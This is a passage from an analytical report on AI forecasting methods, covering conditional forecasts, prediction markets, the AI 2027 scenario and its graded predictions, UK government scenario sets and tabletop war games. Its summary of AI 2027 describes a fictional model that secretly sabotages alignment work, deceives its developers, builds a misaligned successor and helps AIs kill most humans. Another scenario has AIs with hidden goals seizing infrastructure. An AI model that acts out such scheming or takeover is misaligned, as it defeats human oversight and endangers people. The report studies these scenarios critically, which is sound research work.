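A forecaster who knew all this would correctly say that alignment has a 60% chance of success if governments reach an agreement and a 30% chance if they don't. But in this example the agreement itself has no effect on whether alignment succeeds. If a diplomat somehow persuaded reckless governments to sign, the chance of success would still be 15%. So the earlier calculation, that raising the chance of an agreement by one percentage point raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.30 points, holds only if the agreement causes the whole difference between 60% and 30%.

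The bias can also run the other way. If governments agreed only after a frightening accident had shown that alignment was harder than anyone thought, agreements would mostly occur in dangerous worlds. The conditional forecasts would then make an agreement look less helpful than it was, or even harmful.

A forecast about war shows the same problem. Sentinel, a forecasting team, estimated a 39% chance that the United States would place more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July 2026. The team expected hostilities to end around August 12 if this happened and around May 30 if it did not. Sending troops might prolong a war, but a government is also more likely to send them into a war that already looks long. The 74-day gap therefore does not estimate how much sooner the war would end if the United States did not send the troops.

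In the conditional-trees study, superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk fell by about a fifth when they assumed there would be no aligned general AI by 2070, while the experts' rose by about half. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned general AI as a sign that nobody had built general AI at all. This reasoning seems to explain why the question, in the last row of the table, scored low among superforecasters.

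This doesn't matter to someone who wants early warning of danger, because a sign can be reliable without being a cause. But a planner choosing a policy needs to ask a different question, such as how much the risk would fall if governments signed for reasons unrelated to how safe the world already was. Another remedy is to add the common cause to the tree as an earlier node. Among the cautious worlds in the table, alignment succeeds 75% of the time with or without an agreement, so the agreement's apparent benefit disappears. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a later stage in which experts and skilled forecasters predict which policies would reduce a risk most.

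### Conditional questions in public

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the extinction question to the public, along with four of the study's most informative indicators and four conditional pairs. For each pair, forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if an indicator happens and the chance if it doesn't. The extinction question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), stood at 2% among 76 forecasters in October 2025. In January 2025, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%, so a minority must have given very high figures.

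The public has also forecast at least one of the indicators. In October 2024, twelve people on Metaculus gave a 70% chance that developers will shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050, and in May 2025 the probability on Manifold was 66%. Both figures are above the superforecasters' 38% and the experts' 54% in the original study, though the samples are tiny.

Manifold also has a market for the conditional pairs. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* showed these prices:

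| Indicator | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |

These prices can't all be right. An overall estimate has to lie between the two figures in each pair, so the second row allows at most 13% and the third at least 13%. They agree only at exactly 13%, which would mean that revenue is certain to keep doubling and that developers are certain never to shut down such a system. With Manifold's 66% for a shutdown, the third row implies an overall risk of about 34%. Only two traders seem to have taken part, so nobody had much reason to correct the prices. Even with many traders, only one half of each pair in a conditional market can be checked, and nobody could collect on a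 bet that humanity would die out.

Readers can misinterpret a conditional forecast if they overlook its condition. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), 241 forecasters gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95% of humanity. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) asks about extinction in a world with general AI and got an answer of 2%. The figures are compatible because the first assumes that a catastrophe has already happened. Sentinel's median date of 2039 for superintelligent AI also has conditions: it assumes that neither governments nor companies slow development and that no catastrophe intervenes. Quoting 2039 as the team's overall forecast therefore leaves out every branch with a slowdown or a catastrophe.

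One of the original 75 questions, on whether AI systems are writing academic reviews and commercial apps by themselves, resolves in 2026. The 13 that the superforecasters studied closely have deadlines in 2030 or later, although several could resolve as yes before then. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to the participants as the questions resolve to check whether their estimates of extinction risk have changed as much as they predicted.

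## The record of single-path AI scenarios

The two best-known mainline scenarios about AI made predictions for years that have already passed, while most questions in the conditional-trees study have deadlines years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021 and later led the team behind the second, AI 2027, published in April 2025.

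### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote the story one year at a time, taking each year's events as given when he wrote the next. He meant to continue past the arrival of general AI, but he lost his nerve and stopped at 2026, as he and Lifland said when they announced AI 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo in its introduction with foreseeing four things more than a year before ChatGPT came out: chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps; inference scaling, or using more computing power to produce each answer; sweeping export controls on AI chips; and $100 million training runs. It also says he got many things wrong.

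Kokotajlo's dates were less accurate. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while Kokotajlo had expected this in mid-2024. AI also first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, which Kokotajlo had expected in 2025. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen.

This is a good record, but the people who compiled it were not neutral. Alexander helped write AI 2027, and the rest of the team had an interest in presenting their lead author's earlier work as a success. Anyone can find correct predictions in a long story if nobody has agreed beforehand which sentences count. Kokotajlo's credit also depends on what other well-informed people expected in 2021, since some of them may have made the same guesses. The story stops before general AI, so its accuracy is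 weak evidence of how well he can predict the outcome.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about how a crisis might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people.

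The team said its goal was predictive accuracy, but this applied more to the outline than to the details. In his AXRP interview, Lifland says they tried to write what they thought most likely about the timing, the AI's misalignment and the government's involvement, and then had to fill in many details they considered unlikely. For example, they gave the AI one specific set of goals that he recalls thinking was perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

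### The story up to the vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to build general AI. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 is speeding up the company's algorithmic research by 50%. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research into a collective led by the company DeepCent. Chinese spies steal the next model, Agent-2, in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than the best human programmers.

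By September OpenBrain has Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and together the copies produce a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only where it could check the answers. As a result, Agent-4 has its own goals and secretly works against the company.

The safety team finds two kinds of inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that its reasoning involves deception and AI takeover surprisingly often. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the US government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders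 in response to oversee OpenBrain. The committee must vote on whether to slow down while DeepCent is only two months behind.

The scenario branches at this vote. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues at almost full speed, and Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its own goals. Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and robots that build more robots transform the economy in 2028. The United States and China make a deal to end their race by putting AIs with jointly agreed goals on new chips, unaware that both countries' AIs are misaligned. By 2030 the AIs run nearly everything, and they release a biological weapon that kills almost all humans.

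In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a safer way of developing AI. It has only a few months to do this and can't be sure that the new systems are aligned, but they turn out to be. The US again makes a deal with China, whose AI is again misaligned, but this time the American AI isn't, and humans stay in control.

### Why there are two endings

The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then asked what would most likely keep humans in control if events reached the same vote. In this report's terms, the race ending belongs to a mainline scenario and the slowdown ending is a favourable branch. However, the diagram is not a full scenario tree, because the story gives no probabilities for the vote or what follows it.

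Lifland says the team wrote the second ending to show what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident of catastrophe than they were, and they hoped to reach a wider audience.

The second ending was harder to write. For a while the team tried to write one in which humanity survives even if solving alignment takes much longer than two or three months. They couldn't make it realistic, because a long slowdown required geopolitical assumptions they didn't believe. In the published version, OpenBrain slows down briefly, and this happens to be enough.

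Some readers found the slowdown ending too lucky and thought only the race ending was realistic. Lifland largely agrees. He accepts his interviewer's suggestion that humanity gets luckier in several places than it should, and says all the authors would at least agree that the people in the story could not have been confident of success. *AI 2027* also warns that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Its authors prefer slowing down to racing, but reject many of the other choices in both endings. *AI 2040* later set out their recommendations.

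The failed attempt is some evidence that a good outcome is hard to reach from that vote. It is weaker evidence that good outcomes are hard to reach in general, because by then the scenario already had a misaligned AI in charge of OpenBrain's research and a rival two months behind. A future in which governments act in 2026, or in which Agent-4 turns out to be aligned, would have diverged from the story long before October 2027. As in the example tree, a single favourable branch could omit most of the good futures, especially when it starts so late.

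Even the slowdown ending depends on Agent-4 not resisting shutdown. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published on its own blog, questions that assumption. It also replaces OpenBrain's comfortable lead over its American competitors with two rivals only a month behind.

The pair of endings can also look like a rhetorical device, since one vote leads to extinction and the other to survival. Lifland lends this some support by saying that a story makes the subject feel more pressing than an abstract argument would, and that the team had audiences in mind when it added the second ending. But the authors say they weren't aiming for any particular ending when they wrote the first, and they deny mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. I see no reason to doubt them, but the format can still mislead readers,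 who may assume that two endings of similar prominence are about equally likely. The authors thought the race ending was more likely.

### Why the date stayed at 2027

By publication, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, the rapid improvement of AI by AI, had slipped to 2028. The story kept 2027 partly because that was still his most likely year and partly, Alexander explains, because changing the date would have been annoying. Lifland confirms that moving it by even a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

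Other members of the team had later medians. Lifland's was 2030 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply. Alexander therefore suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five futures. The introduction to *AI 2027*, however, calls the scenario the team's "best guess". In November 2025 the team added a note there saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

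By January 2026, many people had taken the title of *AI 2027* as its forecast. That month HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a story from *The Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and that his team now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. The team's forecasts had moved later, but the article exaggerated the change by comparing the team's new median with the date in the old scenario.

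### The models behind the date

The team published a quantitative model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. It extrapolated AI "time horizons", the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection concerned the model's "superexponential" option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

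An invented example shows the problem. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take only 45 more:

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. An AI that starts with a horizon of one hour reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 34 months, and one that starts at one minute takes 42 months. If every doubling took five months, the second AI would be about 30 months behind the first instead of eight. On a curve like this, the forecast depends mostly on the assumption that doublings speed up, and surprisingly little on today's measurements.

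titotal also complained that a graph the team had shared did not match its model. The team later acknowledged a mistake in how it had generated the curve and added a correct one. In July 2025 it reported changes that moved the model's median back by a year and a half. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model that December and put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

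The team has since conceded much of the criticism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons. It is unclear what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. The team now gives more weight to "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up software engineers.

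The story depended on the model less than this dispute suggests. Lifland says the team finished the timelines forecast fairly late, and that it mainly explained their reasoning rather than determining the plot. Faults in the model therefore undermine the story less. But the date then rested largely on the team's judgement, and the model supported it less than a reader might have assumed. Lifland had already discounted the model's median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, choosing 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

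### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026 the team graded what it had said about 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress". A score of 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story, and 0.5 that it moved half as fast. Some of the comparisons were:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
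| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team's headline result was that progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, but this figure depends on the averaging method. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, the team averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team thought its method was better because computing power is a weaker indicator of AI's abilities than other measures. That is reasonable, though a different grader could have defended 75%.

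Coding time horizons scored 1.04 against a typical path from the team's original model and 0.66 against the curve it had drawn by mistake. One author wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that the score for how much AI speeds up AI software research was 17%. That score was low mostly because the team had reduced its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up after a study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools slowed some programmers down.

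An invented example shows how such a revision can distort a score. A forecaster estimates that a quantity is at 10 and predicts that it will double to 20 within a year. At the end of the year, they find that it is at 10 but had started at 5. The quantity fell short of 20, but it did double as predicted. Measured from the original estimate of 10, however, it would appear to have made no progress.

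The team uses the score to adjust its dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the process would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

A second grading followed in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts reality at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace and uses 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase since February may come from a change in which predictions were graded. The update dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been slow, but also those about computing power in late 2025, which were mostly on pace. The increase therefore isn't a clean measure of whether AI progress sped up.

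They found their predictions for 2026 partly accurate. They thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", seemed wrong, since there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. They were most wrong about how much the public would care about AI, although they wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

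By November the comparison had changed again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Nine months earlier, the scenario had scored worst on a closely related measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

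The update's authors all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They published the update quickly and warn that it may contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says he thinks they have moved in the right direction, but he puts the chance of arrival in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027 and plans that work only if they happen later.

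I would not treat the November estimate as a vindication of the original model, because the forecasters had already abandoned it for one that was too slow. The sequence does show that a pace calculated from one year's data can be a poor guide to the next, especially if AI has begun to speed up its own development.

The new forecast is also not directly comparable with the old ones. Until August 2026 the team had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed no slowdown. The forecasts are now explicitly conditional on AI being developed as fast as is technically feasible, so they cover only the branches without a slowdown.

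### What the gradings cannot show

Every prediction graded so far comes before the October 2027 vote, so both endings share it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an author gives the shared story a 10% chance and, if it happens, gives the race ending a 70% chance and the slowdown ending a 30% chance. The full paths then have probabilities of 7% and 3%. If every shared event happens, these rise to 70% and 30%. Both endings are now ten times as likely as before, but the race ending is still about 2.3 times as likely as the slowdown ending.

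Early events can shift these odds only if they are more likely before one ending than before the other, as a few of the graded items might be. The gap between the American companies is smaller than in the story, which probably makes it harder for one of them to slow down alone. China's failure to merge its projects might make slowing down easier. Neither helps predict how the committee would vote, or whether a few months would be enough to fix the AI.

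Alignment, the most important question in AI 2027, may also be the hardest to grade. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that predictions about revenue and benchmark scores can be checked against numbers, while claims about alignment can't be falsified until something goes badly wrong. In the scenario, Agent-4 appears aligned for some time, so a real company reporting no serious problems would be consistent with either ending.

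The graded part of the scenario was also the easier part to forecast. The authors say they relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation for 2025 and 2026, and that their uncertainty grows substantially after that. Two of their clearer misses, on China and on public opinion, were about politics, and the scenario's endings depend on politics far more than its opening does. Their good revenue forecasts are therefore little reason to trust their forecast of a treaty between two superpowers.

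### Objections to telling one detailed story

Some critics reject the whole exercise. HotNews.ro reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called AI 2027 a work of fiction. AI 2027 itself compares its task to predicting the course of a third world war and calls it impossible, but argues that writing everything out revealed connections that would otherwise have been missed. It was also written so that people could check years later who had been right.

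This is a good defence of writing the story but a weaker defence of relying on it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027. A politician with little time may remember the stolen model and the biological weapon but forget that the authors considered such details unlikely.

In the same HotNews.ro article, Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, makes the narrower objection that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that enormous inertia in the real world will delay social change. Delays seem much more likely in the robot economy of 2028, which requires factories, mines and power stations, than in the acceleration of 2027, which takes place mostly inside one company that can adopt its own tools quickly.

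*My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the story "way off" and makes its own predictions for the end of 2027. It predicts, among other things, that nothing particularly scary will have happened and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. If METR's estimate is right, the second prediction already looks doubtful, though that depends on what counts as meaningful improvement.

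## Scenario sets and simulated futures

A planner who doesn't want to rely on one story like AI 2027 can prepare for several futures at once. The UK government has built two sets of AI scenarios to help its officials do this. It built the first quickly in 2023 to have it ready for the AI Safety Summit that November, and the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how.

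### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The team consulted more than 70 experts and listed 27 uncertain factors that could shape the future of AI. It grouped them under five headings: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. For each heading it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, for example, AI either sets its own goals and improves itself or only responds to requests under human oversight. Five headings with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.

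The team then used morphological analysis, which rules out combinations of outcomes that can't plausibly occur together. Analysts can check the 40 possible pairs of outcomes instead of examining all 32 combinations in full, and each incompatible pair eliminates the eight combinations that contain it. This left 13 combinations, and experts voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting. The team wrote a story for each and scored it from 1 to 5 under every heading. For example, a high score for access means that powerful models are widely available.

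| Scenario (2023) | Cooperation | Safety | Access | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No scenario in the table scores above 3 for cooperation. A department could use the set to test how its plans would cope with rivalry between countries, but it would learn little about what to do if countries worked together well. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out mostly favourable scenarios. It wanted officials to test new policies against the scenarios, so it assumed that the UK government would introduce none. Most of the experts thought a good future would require new policies.

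The Government Office for Science's June update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), kept the earlier method but made job losses a separate heading, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. It again left out any UK policy intervention and gave no likelihoods. AI progress slows in two of the new scenarios (Slow Burn and Open Frontier), continues in two (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy), and accelerates rapidly in one (Take-Off).

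The team added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. In this scenario, AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could, people still supervise most of the work, and allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that everyone complies. This future is more favourable than any in the 2023 set. However, even at the top of the cooperation scale, countries that share standards for governing AI continue to compete and to build military AI. The scale doesn't extend to an agreement to slow AI development, which many favourable branches depend on.

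### Why a set is not a tree

The scenarios in these sets can overlap, unlike the leaves of a scenario tree. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each scenario, and thinks the future could begin as one and turn into another. The sets also lack branch points, so a reader can't trace Slow Burn and Open Frontier back to a single event that separates them.

One layer of the 2026 set does resemble a tree. By 2030 AI progress will have slowed, continued or taken off, and a forecaster could divide 100% probability among the three. Below that layer, though, some branches are missing. In Take-Off, AI systems have picked up hidden goals during training and gained control of critical infrastructure. The set has no scenario in which progress takes off and the systems do what their developers intended, so a reader can't infer from the set that a take-off would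 end badly.

Even when officials don't know how likely each future is, a set of scenarios can still show them whether a policy depends on an assumption that may be false. Suppose a government plans to regulate AI by supervising the few companies that develop the most powerful models. This could work if those companies keep control of their models. The Government Office for Science concludes that effective rules may have to cover other developers and users too in futures where anyone can download and modify such a model.

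Departments can also look for measures that help in every scenario. The 2023 exercise identified several, including training people to use AI safely and building international cooperation. But a measure that helps in all five scenarios isn't necessarily the best use of money, because another might help enormously in one scenario and not at all in the rest. To choose between them, a department needs at least a rough idea of how likely that one scenario is.

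### Endings and pathways

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, is closer to a tree. Each of its five scenarios has one opening and two endings. In the Plateau scenario, progress slows until 2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI stakes its future on one enormous training run. If the new model disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes a cheap, useful tool. Technical success leads to the worse ending, in which a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers strip out its safeguards, and automated cyberattacks overwhelm retailers and local governments. Neither branch has a stated probability.

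The centre chose its nine features of the world from a list of 25, dropping those that mattered mainly as causes or effects of the others. It then ruled out some combinations, including futures in which the United States and China race for strategic advantage before AI has begun to automate AI research, because it thought governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a security priority until then.

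Such rules can eliminate more futures than intended. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out futures in which, without an international agreement, one developer is a year ahead of all its competitors while the American lead over China is less than a year. That combination is impossible if the leading developer is American. If it is Chinese, both conditions could hold, at least on a literal reading, because the American lead would be negative and therefore less than a year. The rule would then exclude futures in which China is well ahead.

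Outside experts corrected some of the centre's other assumptions. In its first draft, an arms race led to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two sides might instead settle into a long standoff, which the centre added as a separate ending. The 20 experts it consulted included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and it also used AI 2027's estimates of computing power, so any similarity between its scenarios and AI 2027 is only weak evidence that both are right.

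The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, chose the two scenarios in its AI Pathways because people often mention them but rarely describe them in practical detail. In the Tool AI pathway, powerful systems that assist people and have little autonomy provide many of the benefits people expect from general AI. The d/acc (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway describes progress through many independent projects, especially ones that help people defend themselves.

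The institute says it isn't prescribing a single preferred outcome, but it wants readers to consider which of these futures are worth pursuing. Both pathways are plausible only under specific conditions, much like favourable branches in a scenario tree. They may overlap, since decentralized groups could build tool-like AI.

The institute also worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones in each pathway. Forecasters can estimate the probability of a milestone, and later check whether it was reached, without judging the whole pathway. The accompanying $5,000 prize rewarded the quality of comments rather than the accuracy of forecasts.

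### Too many futures to read

Scenario writers have to leave out most possible futures. If they describe the world with ten parameters that have five possible values each, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Spending one minute on each, day and night, would take more than 18 years.

Morphological analysis makes this more manageable because analysts check only 1,125 pairs of values, and each incompatible pair removes 390,625 combinations. But an analyst who wrongly rules out a pair loses the same number of possible futures. Checking pairs also can't reveal every conflict, because three conditions may be impossible together even though any two of them are compatible.

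Convergence Analysis describes how two teams of researchers dealt with this problem. Hua and Belfield studied whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. Their parameters could be combined in 486 ways, so they considered them largely one at a time. This is quick, but it misses interactions between parameters. For instance, if general AI arrives early, that might be bad if alignment is hard and good if alignment is easy, which can't be seen by considering timing alone.

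Kilian and colleagues defined 14 parameters, which gave over 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. The four scenarios summarize what experts expect, so they have predictive value only if those expectations do.

### Robust decision making

Another approach, robust decision making, uses a computer to test a policy against thousands of simulated futures. Analysts define what counts as failure and build a simple model of how the policy would perform under different conditions. The computer generates the futures by varying the uncertain quantities, and records where the policy fails. The analysts then look for conditions the failures share, revise the policy to deal with them, and run it through the futures again.

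In a hypothetical example, a government plans to test every powerful new AI model before its release. Its team can do 1,000 weeks of testing a year. Nobody knows how many models companies will release each year (from 10 to 50) or how long each will take to test (from 10 to 50 weeks). The policy fails if the testers can't keep up, which happens when the number of models multiplied by the weeks per model exceeds 1,000.

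The computer draws 10,000 futures at random from these ranges, and the policy fails in about 3,650 of them. A search program then looks for a simple description of the failures and finds that about two thirds of them occur in futures with more than 30 models a year and more than 30 weeks of testing per model. The policy fails in 99% of such futures, though it can cope with many models or slow testing alone.

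The government could revise the plan by doubling the team at once, which would reduce failures from 36% of futures to 3%. Or it could hire the second team only when the workload approaches the limit. If hiring were immediate, this would work just as well, and the government would pay for the extra staff in fewer than half of the futures. But hiring and training take time, so the government would need a signpost, an observable sign that appears early enough for it to act. Companies' plans for new models could be one, if the companies shared them.

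The 36% depends on the ranges the analysts chose, so it is not the probability that the original plan will fail. If they had allowed for up to 100 models a year, the plan would have failed in 66% of the futures. It would still have failed under the same conditions, which is why practitioners care more about those conditions than about the percentage.

The results also help show how accurate a forecast needs to be. Suppose the second team costs £10 million a year, an overload would do £50 million of damage, and the team would almost always prevent it. If the government has to decide now, hiring the team is worthwhile when the chance of an overload is above about 20%. Two officials who put the chance at 30% and 80% can therefore agree to hire it without settling their disagreement.

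The method can only test the plan against possibilities included in the model. If the model leaves out the possibility that companies hide their AI systems' abilities from the testers, the simulation could count the plan as a success in futures where it would fail. Drawing a million futures instead of 10,000 would not reveal this error.

### What tabletop games add

Players in a game can do things that no modeller thought to include. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent the US and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn covers two years, and every team chooses its policies and divides up its AI research without knowing the others' choices. Teams can also act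 in secret. A facilitator then determines what happens, often by rolling dice. As the game goes on, the teams approach an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Teams stole AI models or research secrets in nearly every game. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. In quite a few games, a government and company that had fallen behind attacked the leaders to stop them from deploying it. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and in those, at least one team often broke the agreement in secret.

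No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all the games. Many players knew about AI risk, and almost every game had at least one team that argued for safety. Players sometimes paused development at an earlier stage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often prevented a catastrophe, but they suspect that such caution is less realistic.

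This is evidence that people who understand a danger may still go ahead when a rival is about to, even if the stakes are imaginary. It suggests that a plan should not depend on a company stopping at the last moment.

In some games, strong safety work did not lead to a good outcome because a state that was losing the race started a war rather than accept its rival's dominance. The example tree counts every path with successful alignment as good, so it may need another node after alignment succeeds, for whether a rival attacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement protecting each side's autonomy was often necessary for the best outcomes.

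However, the games can't be used to estimate the probability of that node. Even if they had been 43 random draws from the real future, zero delays would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. And they were far from random. The designers gave each team win conditions, made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. When there was a treaty, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it wanted to comply or defect, which may have given players the idea of cheating.

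The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or AI governance, or were training to. Most players were American or European, and they tended to portray China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety. This portrayal reflects the players' beliefs about China, which may be correct.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Their conclusions are more convincing about how something could happen than about how often it did. The AI Futures Project similarly used its own exercises as material for writing AI 2027.

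### Should planners withhold probabilities?

The Government Office for Science defends its decision to leave out likelihoods by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't even know the range of possible outcomes. It argues that such uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities", so giving a number would suggest knowledge that people don't have.

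The record of AI forecasting gives this argument some support. Convergence Analysis notes that experts' answers about AI change with the wording of the question, and that forecasters have no similar past events from which to calculate how often a transition to advanced AI goes well. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, Metaculus forecasts only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. In a later tournament, experts and superforecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without agreeing.

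Probabilities may also distract readers. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it. An official might skip a scenario with a 5% chance, even if it contained the most dangerous problem in the set.

The government scenarios assume that the UK will introduce no new AI policy, although the office called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Each scenario as written is therefore very improbable. A useful probability would have to be conditional on UK inaction, and many readers would probably overlook that condition.

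People who withhold probabilities still have to judge likelihood. The 2023 team discarded 19 of its 32 combinations, mainly because they seemed implausible or incoherent, and calling a future implausible means giving it a low probability. The 2026 update also says that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. Without numbers, readers can't tell how confident the authors are or check later whether they were right. Readers may also assign their own probabilities, perhaps by treating the five scenarios as equally likely, which would give a take-off a 20% chance only because one of the five scenarios describes one.

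A poor forecasting record is a reason for wide ranges and frequent revision, but it doesn't show that every probability is equally good. Someone who gives a take-off by 2030 a 5% to 40% chance is very uncertain, but has still ruled out treating it as negligible or nearly certain. The strongest argument for probabilities is that budgets are limited. A government that spends money preparing for one future can't spend it on another, so its choices imply a view about which futures matter more, even if nobody writes that view down.

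There is a good case for not assigning probabilities to whole scenarios, because they overlap, contain many incidental details and depend on conditions that won't hold. The case is much weaker for the underlying questions, such as whether AI progress will slow, continue or take off by 2030, which a forecaster could define clearly and check later. If one department gave a take-off a 5% chance and another gave it 40%, both could use the Take-Off scenario to test their plans, but they should probably spend different amounts preparing for it.

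## A favourable branch written out in full: AI 2040

The UK government's scenarios leave out any agreement to slow AI development. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a prescriptive scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, follows a favourable branch and describes such an agreement year by year. The United States and China make a deal in 2029 and let AI improve gradually under joint supervision. As a result, superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project's announcement calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the project considers it plausible enough to aim for.

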